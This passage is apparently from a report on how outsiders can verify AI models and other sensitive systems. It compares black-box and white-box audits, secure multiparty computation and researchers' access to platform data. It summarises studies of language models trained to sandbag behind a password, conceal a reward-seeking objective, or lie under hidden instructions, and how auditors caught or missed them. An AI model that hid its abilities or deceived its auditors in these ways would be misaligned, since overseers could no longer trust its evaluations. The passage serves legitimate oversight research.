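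Publishing the test reports or the source code would not have been enough, because only specialists could evaluate them. The court also did not accept that ballot secrecy justified weaker checks. Secrecy protects the moment when a voter marks the ballot, and the public can monitor what happens to the ballot afterwards. The court suggested machines that also produce a paper record, which voters could inspect and officials could recount. It left open whether some other technology might satisfy the rule.

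The judges didn't consider end-to-end verification, which meets their standard only in part. Anyone can check a code against a website, but very few people can judge whether a proof about the tally is sound. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, celebrated the judgment as the end of a "culture of expertism", in which voters depended on someone else's assurance that the system was reliable. It thought the conditions amounted in practice to a ban on voting computers.

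Defenders of cryptographic voting can reply that people already rely on experts for most things they can't check, and that it matters whether they can choose those experts. Romanov and colleagues draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that people who lack knowledge transfer their trust to those who have it. Supporters place this kind of trust in their political parties. In the Nedap case, voters had to trust one official institute whose reports they couldn't read. In Takoma Park, a defeated candidate could have asked any cryptographer to check the published data.

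This answers the complaint about secret tests, but not the whole of the court's argument. If two cryptographers disagree about a proof, most voters cannot tell who is right, whereas they can check a recount of paper ballots by watching it. The Swiss flaw also shows that an expert may need to examine the code behind a proof as well as the proof itself. Elections can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping paper ballots.

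AI oversight has no equivalent of a paper recount, because no layperson could confirm by hand which model produced an answer. People who can check a proof can rely on it directly, but everyone else needs a checker they trust. Checking a FlashProve proof is quick, but someone must also confirm that the checking software is sound and that the commitment belongs to the right model. A regulator, a consumer group and a foreign government could each hire specialists to do this if the developer publishes its proofs and the software. If the developer shows them only to an auditor of its choice, the public will have to trust that auditor, much as Germans who voted by machine in 2005 had to trust a count they could not check.

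## What auditors miss without a model's internals

An auditor the public trusts can still be wrong if it has seen too little. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outsiders checking the leading AI systems could often do no more than send questions and read the answers, and only if the developer agreed. Computer scientists call this black-box access. With white-box access, an auditor can also retrain a model, read its weights, and read its activations, which are the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. Grey-box access falls between the two.

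*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. Black-box testers can't try every possible input, so they can find faults but can't rule them out. An auditor with access to the internals can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure, and can retrain the model to restore abilities the developer suppressed.

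Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box auditor could only collect conversations in which it didn't pander. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum auditors need. They point out that a model's answers show how it behaves in use, and that the same method works on any model design. They left open when an auditor needs more access, and Cen has since helped measure this.

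### Three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources together: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. The auditor in each task was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. The researchers measured computing power by the probe's size and ran every combination of resources 64 times.

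In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups of people. A gap of 0.10 would mean that approval rates differed by 10 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor with enough of the model's outputs can calculate the gap by averaging them for each group.

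The second task was to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a bank asked about one applicant might report its decision on another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. They chose substitute inputs that resembled the real ones but led to the opposite decision with similar confidence. They scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

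A probe given only the classifiers' decisions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Adding the raw score behind each yes or no raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average. The classifiers had three hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05, for a total of about 0.69.

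Cheating was much easier to catch when the researchers chose substitutes without matching the model's confidence. The raw score alone was then enough for near-perfect detection, because most of the substitutes were borderline cases.

A proof system such as FlashProve could detect a swapped answer without showing the auditor any internals, because the answer would fail the check. Access to internals made the difference for a statistical auditor here, but a developer willing to spend the computation on proofs could keep the internals hidden.

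The third task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Users asked whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. On average it scored:

| | 100 replies to learn from | 3,000 replies to learn from |
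|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer therefore improved the probe's score more than a 30-fold increase in data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit of access also varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model might not suit another.

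The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they were not trained on. With the most training data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, models lied by picking the wrong letter in multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and the probe for Meta's Llama scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Probes with access to hidden layers did slightly worse on this test than probes given only word probabilities, perhaps because they had picked up details specific to the lies they were trained on.

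In these simulations, the researchers knew the right answers and could train the probes on thousands of labelled examples, whereas a real auditor rarely has a list of a model's lies. On the other hand, a better probe might get more out of the same resources, since the classifiers were tiny and took only five numbers as input. The experiments also went no further than reading activations, so they don't show what an auditor could gain by retraining a model, reading its training data, or choosing each question after seeing the last answer.

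### Searching for an unknown problem

In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a problem for themselves. They trained a language model to seek high scores from its training process by whatever means worked, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an interface failed. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is only one failure, and the comparison can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

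Access to internals was not enough in a harder game about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent up to 160 hours questioning the models and reading their activations, but classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labelling all three honest models as sandbagging. Reading the activations produced some correct warnings, but odd habits the first team had added to the models, such as using double negatives, set off false alarms.

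When the auditors could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it didn't reliably show which models were. But an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

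*AuditBench* provides a larger comparison, and its results suggest that deeper access is not always better. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. Using chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its most effective tool needed no access to internals. The tool used a second model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%.

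Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best black-box tools. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, the activation tools did worse on average than chat alone. Unfiltered readings were too long and noisy for the agent to use, and false leads distracted it from asking better questions.

These results don't show that a public chat window is enough, because the best tools require an interface that continues raw text or lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards can hide a model's real abilities and that query limits can make results statistically unreliable. A developer could fix both problems for an auditor without revealing any internals.

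Retraining may also reveal more than reading activations does. *AuditBench* did not test retraining as a tool, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a retraining method worked on all seven *AuditBench* models it was tried on. The researchers had first excluded six others that did not show their behaviour clearly enough, so this success rate isn't comparable with the agent's 58%.

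### Testing internals without seeing them

Optimists about privacy-enhancing technologies can accept this evidence and still argue that auditors don't need to see a model's internals, only to run tests on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would guarantee to both sides that only the final result of an evaluation gets out.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) thought enclaves were the most promising way to give external evaluators secure access to a model's internals, but didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Pour Demain, the think tank Farrell wrote for, has since shown with GLM-5.1 that they can.

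Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any test on a model but can't copy its weights. Auditors could write their tests using a mock model, much as the researcher did in the 2024 enclave pilot.

Several of the experiments would work this way. In the lie-detection task, averaging one hidden layer of Llama over the words in a reply still leaves 8,192 numbers per reply, or about 25 million for 3,000 replies. An enclave could train the probe on these and release only 3,000 scores. For sandbagging, it could retrain a copy of the model on the auditor's correct answer and release only the test results from before and after retraining.

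The reply is weaker when an auditor has to see one result before deciding what to ask next. Bucknall and colleagues mention GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. This looked impressive to people who didn't know that the training data might contain many similar drawings. Once somebody suspects this, a program can search the hidden data for drawings of animals and return a count. But people often get such suspicions by browsing the data.

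An auditor who sees only results may also fail to notice that a test has stopped working. A lie detector still scores every reply when a model tells a new kind of lie, and the scores may look normal. To find out why the detector failed, the auditor would want to read the replies it misjudged and perhaps examine the activations behind them.

One remedy is to let the auditor submit follow-up tests. If both sides had to approve the code each time, as in the 2024 pilot, a long investigation could require hundreds of approvals. The developer could also learn from each request what the auditor suspected. If the two sides instead agreed all the questions at the start, the auditor could not follow up on unexpected findings. The evaluation organisation METR accepted this restriction when it investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026.

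Showing auditors raw activations would let them explore freely, but Casper and colleagues warn that some internal readings could let somebody reconstruct the weights. Suppose one step of a model multiplies 8,192 numbers by a table of weights. Anyone who saw the exact numbers going in and coming out for 8,192 sufficiently varied words, perhaps a few dozen pages of text, could solve for the whole table.

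Another option is an AI investigator inside the enclave, like the one in *Auditor in a box*, which would report only its conclusions. Such an investigator could misread the evidence, as an agent did in one *AuditBench* case. Summaries of test conversations plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as it talked, but the agent mistook this for flattery. An auditor would need to see the summaries to correct the mistake. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the auditor would still be unable to spot the remaining ones from its conclusions alone.

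For open-ended work, Casper and colleagues suggest bringing auditors to a secure room at the developer's offices, where they could explore the model without taking it away. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site work, though they expect governments to resist visits by foreign inspectors. Protecting the developer's secrets would then depend on the auditors' honesty and physical security.

### Which questions suffer most

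Auditors lose least when they want a statistic about a model's outputs. Suppose a developer claims its model answers 95% of medical questions correctly. The auditor collects 10,000 new questions, and the developer runs the model on them and reports which answers were right. If the developer reports 95% correct but the true figure is 94%, at least 100 of the reports must be false. An auditor who rechecked 500 answers at random would almost certainly find a false report.

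*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that auditors can check accuracy, group fairness, harmlessness and several other properties in this way. A margin of error ten times smaller requires about 100 times as many questions, but the auditor rechecks only about ten times as many answers. The two sides' judges can disagree about some answers, as long as the margin of error is more than twice their average disagreement.

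Auditors also lose little without access to a model's internals when they can turn their question about them into a fixed test, such as how well the model performs after retraining. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) designed ZkAudit to prove the results of such tests, but the auditor still has to specify what to test.

Auditors without access to a model's internals lose most when they don't know what is wrong, want to know why the model misbehaves, or need evidence that it has no serious hidden fault. How much they lose depends on what they could have done with the access. On the *AuditBench* models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, so an auditor who couldn't see the activations would have lost very little. Better tools for reading activations would increase that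 loss. An agreement that permits only a fixed list of tests might therefore seem reasonable when the parties sign it and become a serious obstacle a few years later.

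## Where secure computation made blocked cooperation possible

Outside AI, people have sometimes been satisfied with a fixed list of questions, because they needed only one agreed answer and didn't want to show each other the data behind it. Several groups have got such an answer through secure multiparty computation, in which each party splits its data into random-looking shares. Most of them had also considered other methods, so we can ask whether they needed the cryptography.

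### The Danish sugar beet auction

In 2008 several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet, all of whom sold it to one company, Danisco, under contracts that fixed how much each could deliver. After the European Union cut its support for sugar beet, farmers needed a national market for trading these contracts, so that production could move to the farms where it paid best. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* why the market had no obvious auctioneer. Farmers would bid by stating how much they would buy or sell at each price, which reveals a lot about their finances. Danisco could have used this information when it renegotiated the contracts, so letting it run the auction alone was unacceptable. But Danisco also administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts, so running the auction without Danisco was unacceptable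 too.

Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers therefore acted as auctioneer together. Each controlled one of three servers. No server could read the bids alone, although two could have done so by colluding. The servers added up the hidden bids to get total supply and demand at each of 4,000 possible prices. They then found the price at which supply matched demand by halving the range about 12 times, each time announcing only which was larger at the middle price. These announcements revealed nothing beyond the final price, since anyone who knows that price can work out that demand exceeded supply below it and fell short above it.

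On 14 January 2008 the servers processed bids from 1,229 farmers, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The auction ran every year until 2015, when it was no longer needed, according to Partisia, a company that some of the researchers founded.

In a survey of farmers who had just submitted bids, 78% agreed that confidentiality was important and only 3% disagreed. Partisia reports that 86% were satisfied with the confidentiality they got. But Bogetoft and colleagues accept that most farmers would have had no idea what multiparty computation was, so the survey shows demand for secrecy but not for any particular way of providing it. It also excluded any farmers who did not bid because they distrusted the system.

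A trusted third party could probably have run the auction. The organisers rejected a consultancy as too expensive, but the researchers more or less admit that this comparison was unfair, because they worked for free. Their better argument is that Danisco and the growers would have had to agree on who at the consultancy could see the bids and who would be liable for a leak. Because the two sides had conflicting interests, those talks might have stalled the project. Bogetoft and colleagues make the same objection to putting the bids in secure hardware, since somebody still has to install, update and back up the machine. With secure computation, nobody held readable bids, so there was much less to negotiate. But the researchers also say that the chance to get a cheap electronic exchange, "secure or not", was a major reason for going ahead.

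### Tax and university records in Estonia

In Estonia, 43% of students who enrolled in computing courses between 2006 and 2012 had dropped out by the end of 2012. An association of technology companies and universities suspected that employers were hiring students before they could graduate. Checking this required linking university records with tax payments, but Estonian law lets only a few named organisations receive personal tax data.

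*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians got the answer without seeing anyone's records. The education ministry and the tax board split their data into shares for three organisations: the finance ministry's IT centre, the state authority that also runs Estonia's voting servers, and Cybernetica, which wrote the software and employs Bogdanov and colleagues. The statisticians sent queries from an agreed study plan and received only summary statistics. The system processed more than 10 million tax records and 600,000 education records, and preparing them took 16 days of computing. The statisticians found that computing students worked no more than other students during their bachelor's degrees, which counted against the association's theory.

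The team had applied to Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate for permission to use the data. The inspectorate replied that the team didn't need it, because a study that kept the data encrypted and released only statistical summaries would not be processing personal data. Legal researchers at the University of Göttingen agreed, but warned that each new study would need its own check, since a badly designed one could publish facts about identifiable people. The exemption covered only the encrypted part of the work. The ministry had sent the tax board a list of students' identity numbers in the ordinary way, which required a separate contract.

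A similar ruling would greatly help an AI auditor who wanted to query users' conversations. But the Estonian ruling concerned a single study under a European directive that the General Data Protection Regulation has since replaced, so the auditor would have to seek a new one.

This is the only one of these projects with a direct comparison, because the statisticians also did the study with the older method. The tax board would normally release incomes only for groups of at least three similar students. This rule removed 10% to 30% of the students, mostly those with unusual backgrounds, and shifted estimates of how many worked by 4% to 13%. *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017), the statisticians' own account, also calls the differences substantial. The two agencies could therefore have cooperated without secure computation, but with less accurate results.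 The tax board might even have linked the records itself, since the education ministry can release its data under a confidentiality agreement, but both agencies wanted to do less analytical work.

Working on hidden data also made mistakes harder to notice. The software mishandled blank entries and so treated most students as having no income. An analyst then reran the faulty program by accident, and the two errors together wasted about two weeks of computing. Another mistake mislabelled whether students were still studying. The statisticians discovered this very late because the graphs looked plausible. The three organisations shut the system down on the agreed date, before every graph could be redone.

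The same research centre later used the software to study pupils with special educational needs, according to Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study*.

### Boston's wage gap

The best evidence that cryptography can unblock cooperation comes from Boston, because the organisers tried to find a trusted third party and failed. In 2013 the city began recruiting employers to help measure the pay gap between men and women. The employers signed an agreement to provide data for "a report compiled by a third party" (quoted in Varia, *Cryptographically Secure Data Analysis for Social Good*). That plan failed because employers feared that their payroll data would expose them to lawsuits and help their competitors, and the organisations the city approached to hold the data feared lawsuits too (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, *PETs in Practice*, 2024).

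The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which ran the project, spent more than a year consulting experts around the world. Its director said that "it proved impossible to find a solution" until the council met the computer scientist Azer Bestavros, according to Boston University's *Computational Thinking Breaks a Logjam*. In the system his colleagues built, each employer adds random numbers to its pay totals to disguise them. The university receives the disguised totals and the council receives the random numbers. Together they can calculate the sum for all employers, but neither can see any single employer's figures.

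The two could still read everything if they colluded. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, argue that they have no reason to, because possessing the data would make them liable for it. But the council, based at another college in 2015, is now housed at Boston University. If the two still have the same roles, employers rely more on Boston University's good conduct than they did when the two were at separate institutions.

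The first report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*). In 2017 the system covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the area's workforce, and showed a wider gap than federal statistics suggested (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*). The project is still running. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that 101 organisations supplied 125,000 employee records for 2025, and that the gap had fallen from 21 cents to 12 cents in two years, partly because men's pay had dropped.

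Participation is voluntary, so an employer with an embarrassing pay gap can stay away, and some of this change may reflect which employers took part. More than 200 employers have signed the agreement, according to Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025), but only about half that number supplied data for 2025.

Cryptography was probably decisive in Boston, though mainly because it removed a legal risk. A law protecting whoever held the data might have worked as well. Cryptography alone also wasn't enough to win over employers. Himmelsbach and colleagues found that the project took two years to launch, largely because the university had to explain the method to nervous companies and make it simple enough for them to use.

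### When the law collects the data

Since 2025, a Massachusetts law has required employers with at least 100 workers to send the state a copy of the workforce form they already file with the federal government. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) covers about 760,000 employees of companies and nonprofits, six times as many as Boston's latest survey. Boston University analyses the data with secure multiparty computation and then adds differentially private noise, with an epsilon of about 1.2. Each published count has a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the count in the data.

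But the cryptography starts late in the process. The forms arrive as ordinary readable files, some handwritten. The research team extracts the numbers on computers that have never been connected to the internet, corrects large errors by hand, and only then analyses the data in protected form. In Boston, employers disguise their pay totals before submitting them. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* describes the same step for the state, but the state's account of its method doesn't include it, and the private-sector forms contain no pay data because the federal government stopped asking for it.

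Massachusetts therefore relies on a trusted third party. The law exempts individual forms from public records requests, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs*. Even so, the usable forms covered only about 37% of the relevant private workforce. The state also hasn't tested whether a legal duty would have produced the pay data that Boston's employers were afraid to share.

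### Conditions for success

These projects probably give too favourable a picture of secure computation, because people seldom publish their failures and the builders of the systems wrote most of the accounts. Bogdanov and colleagues mention one failure, a 2004 attempt to use secure computation for an annual survey by the Computing Research Association, an American body. The technology was ready, but the researchers met resistance when they tried to deploy it. Nobody knows how many similar attempts went unreported, so the successes can suggest what helps but not how often secure computation works.

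In all the projects, the parties settled on simple questions beforehand. In Boston, the council can't add a question once employers have started to submit data. The auction needed little more than addition and comparison. The Estonian study was more complicated, but its queries were still mostly counts, percentages and medians.

Having somebody with authority to bring the parties together also helped. The mayor did this in Boston, and in Denmark the only buyer and the growers' association both backed the auction. But the Estonian team had to persuade one agency after another. The finance ministry's IT centre would take part only after reviewing the source code. It had no cryptographers, so it accepted academic peer review as evidence that the protocols were secure.

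The projects differ most from AI oversight in what the parties wanted and what they could gain by lying:

| | Who wanted the answer | What a false input could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Danish auction | Farmers, their association and Danisco | Little, because farmers had to trade the amounts they bid |
| Estonian study | Universities and technology companies | Nothing obvious for the agencies that supplied the records |
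| Boston survey | The city, and employers who wanted to see how they compared | Little, because nobody saw one employer's figures |
| Audit of one AI developer | The overseer, and perhaps the developer | A pass that the developer did not deserve |

### The problem of false inputs

Secure computation accepts whatever figures people submit, and its secrecy makes a wrong one harder to trace. Suppose one of 100 equally large Boston employers entered its women's pay in cents instead of dollars. The city's total for women would almost double, and nobody could look through the submissions to find which employer had made the mistake. The software warns employers about odd figures and lets them resubmit while the survey is open. After that, Lapets, Jansen and colleagues say, recovering from a mistake is often impossible. The Massachusetts team could read its forms, so it could compare the numbers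 it extracted from each one with the form's own totals.

Cryptography can check that a hidden input has the right form, though such a check can't show whether a plausible number is true. Bogetoft and colleagues designed a version of the auction in which the servers would reject numbers that were far too large and confirm that each farmer offered to sell more, or buy less, as the price rose. They didn't use it, because it would have slowed the computation and they thought bidders were unlikely to cheat.

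Secrecy removed most of the Boston employers' reason to lie. If one of 100 equally large employers hid a pay gap of 50 cents, the published average would change by only about half a cent, and nobody would have blamed that employer for the true figure. In an audit of a single AI developer, the published result is about that developer alone, so a false input can change the whole result. A developer that had promised to use less than 10 units of computing power but used 12 would have an obvious reason to enter 3.

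The overseer could instead get the data from somebody with less reason to lie, as the Estonian statisticians did when they used tax records rather than students' own accounts of their jobs. For example, if the developer rented its machines, the cloud company could enter the 12 units it had supplied, and the computation could report only that the two figures didn't match, so the overseer would see neither figure. The check would miss computing power from a supplier the overseer didn't know about, and a cloud company might lie to protect a large customer. If the developer owned its datacentres, the overseer would need records from chip sellers or electricity companies, which are less direct evidence of how much computing it did.

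AI developers would resemble Boston's employers more closely if they pooled information about a common threat, such as how often attackers try to steal their models' weights. All of them would benefit from knowing the total, which wouldn't single anyone out. The main difficulty would be the small number of developers. Boston's software won't calculate a total until at least five employers have submitted data, and the developers of the most advanced models might struggle to reach even that number.

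## Researchers' access to social media data

Research on social media resembles AI oversight more closely than wage surveys and auctions do. One powerful company holds the data, outsiders want to know whether its product does harm, and the answer could embarrass the company. The company also has a privacy objection that is hard to dismiss. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained information about tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic who had collected it through a quiz app. After the scandal broke in March 2018, Facebook could cite it as a reason to stop trusting researchers with personal data.

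### Facebook's promise

In April 2018, Facebook promised researchers more data, announcing that it would give a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to an independent group called Social Science One, according to Stanford Law School. The data would include people's clicks on links to other websites. Eight philanthropic funders supported the project, and the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, ran the review of proposals.

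By August 2019, the 83 funded scholars had only part of the data, and some could not finish their research. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, quoted the funders' explanation that sharing the data was more complex, technically and legally, than any of the parties had understood. The funders recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the promised data by 30 September. Facebook missed the deadline. The Hewlett Foundation and the other funders decided not to extend their support, but Social Science One and Facebook said they would continue.

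People disagreed about the reason for the delay. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it was withholding some data because of privacy, security and European data protection law, but an anonymous source told the same reporters that the company was worried about what the researchers might find. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who co-chaired Social Science One, said that many academics were deeply frustrated but that Facebook's privacy objections were "not frivolous".

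In December 2019 Social Science One's European advisers and its two co-chairs complained in a *Public statement* that researchers had received only a "light" version of the data with very little scientific value. They wanted platforms to set out in writing any law that prevented them from sharing data. They also asked for secure places where researchers could analyse the raw personal data, and for independent auditors to check what platforms supplied. Without such auditors, they wrote, every finding would rest on trust that the data were complete and accurate.

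### What the noise cost

Facebook released the full dataset in early 2020, protected by differential privacy. The dataset lists web addresses that people had shared on Facebook, with the number of views, clicks, shares, comments and reactions for each one, broken down by country, age, gender and, for Americans, political leaning. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that Facebook included an address if its public shares, plus a little random noise, came to more than 100. Facebook also removed patterns such as phone numbers from the addresses. It then added noise to the counts and told researchers how much noise it had added to each kind of count.

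As in the census, the noise mattered much less for large totals than for small counts. Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 links with 100 clicks each, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 40. The noise in the total of a million clicks then has a standard deviation of only 4,000, or 0.4% of the total. For this reason, *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) found the noise low enough to estimate the popularity of news sources reliably. But a researcher could have learned almost nothing about which age groups had clicked on one obscure link.

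Noise can also bias the results when researchers study how one count relates to another. Suppose that every 100 extra clicks on a link bring 10 extra comments, and that the true numbers of clicks have a standard deviation of 40 across links. The noise has the same standard deviation, so half of the variance in the published clicks is noise. An ordinary regression, which fits a straight line to the data, would give only about 5 extra comments per 100 clicks. Adding more links would not correct this bias, because the estimate would become more precise but stay near 5.

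Georgina Evans and Gary King, the other co-chair of Social Science One, proposed a correction that uses the published noise levels. In this example, the true clicks and the noise each have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1,600, so the published clicks have a variance of 3,200. A researcher can measure the 3,200 and subtract the known 1,600 for the noise. Half of the variance is real, so the researcher doubles the estimate from 5 comments to 10. This also roughly doubles the margin of error, so the correction removes the bias but not the loss of precision. When an analysis uses several noisy counts, the bias from ignoring the noise can go in either direction. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites Evans and King's finding that ignoring the noise can bias results unpredictably.

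The rule about 100 shares caused a different problem, which no adjustment for the noise would fix. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to their research note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with a representative sample of Americans' clicks on Facebook in December 2018. They measured the dataset both before and after Facebook corrected an error in it:

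| Share of clicks going to | Representative sample | Dataset before correction | Dataset after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 36% |
| Everything else | 74% | 52% | 57% |

Even the corrected dataset made fake news look almost three times as common as it was. People are more likely to share a fake story publicly than an ordinary page with the same number of views, so more of the fake stories passed the threshold for public shares. When Allen and colleagues applied the same threshold to the representative sample, they also got 7%.

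### The missing half of America

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American figures it had given researchers covered only about half of its users in the country. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the figures included only people who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. King said that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data, according to a press report reposted on Slashdot. Persily called the episode an outrage and said it showed why governments should force platforms to share data securely.

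The missing people clicked on fake news less often, so its share fell from 10% to 7% when Facebook added them back. Doubling every count would not have corrected that share. The missing data had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests the mistake was accidental.

None of the privacy tools would have detected that Facebook's data left out half the country, because they all work on whatever data the company enters. Facebook could have cryptographically committed to the incomplete records and proved in zero knowledge that it had counted them correctly. Discovering the omission required another source of information.

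Feinberg reported in The Independent that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content and noticed that they didn't agree. If Facebook had not happened to publish those figures, researchers might have gone on using the faulty dataset for years. Giglietto had also signed the 2019 statement that asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data.

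### Independence by permission

Facebook (now Meta) tried a closer kind of collaboration for the 2020 US presidential election. Outside academics designed studies together with the company's own researchers, who handled the raw data. Joshua Tucker of New York University, one of the scholars whose work the earlier delays had disrupted, led the academics with Talia Stroud of the University of Texas. In several experiments, the company changed what consenting users saw for about three months, for example by showing posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm. The first papers, published in 2023, reported that such changes greatly altered what people saw but had no measurable effect on political polarisation.

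Noisy statistics could not have answered these questions, because only the company could alter people's feeds. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent rapporteur, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. Meta had controlled the data, shaped the agenda and set the limits of the academics' work, so his criticism would have applied just as much if they had worked through perfect encryption.

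### Remote queries at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

OpenMined's work with social media platforms tested whether outsiders could study a recommendation algorithm without seeing the data. The work grew out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced that they would pay for software to study how algorithms affect what people see. Twitter's head of legal and policy said the software could greatly expand researchers' ability to understand these effects while protecting users, as RNZ (2022) reported.

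*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the pilot at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The company loaded a dataset onto a secure server. For each video, it included the title, tags and a measure of how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers received mock data to practise on. They then proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and sent their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and ran the code. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

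At LinkedIn, researchers queried about 70 million rows, each recording the post that the platform's algorithm placed at the top of a user's feed in one session. OpenDP, which makes software for differential privacy, says that LinkedIn required noise in the answers and set the privacy budgets. The researchers studied how the algorithm distributed job advertisements across industries. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, they also found that LinkedIn spread recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. These results describe how private systems behave, but a few videos might receive most of the recommendations simply because most people like them.

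Because the researchers never saw the underlying data, they also avoided much of the legal review and liability that usually comes with such access. In its account of its PySyft software, OpenMined uses these pilots to support its claim that privacy and trade secrets need not block outside oversight. Two willing platforms and four researchers are limited evidence for such a broad claim, particularly as other organisations still needed OpenMined's help to use the software on private data. The published findings also include little about terrorist content, which was the reason for the project.

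Beers and Toner point out that in all of OpenMined's deployments so far, the data owner could approve or refuse every question. A company could therefore allow a question about suggestive videos and refuse one about extremism. It could also choose which records to load, and the researchers had no independent way to check that these were complete. Facebook's noisy dataset was better in one respect. The noise protected users whatever a researcher asked, so Facebook had no privacy reason to vet each question. Beers and Toner want legislation to compel companies to answer important questions that they would rather decline.

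### What companies took away

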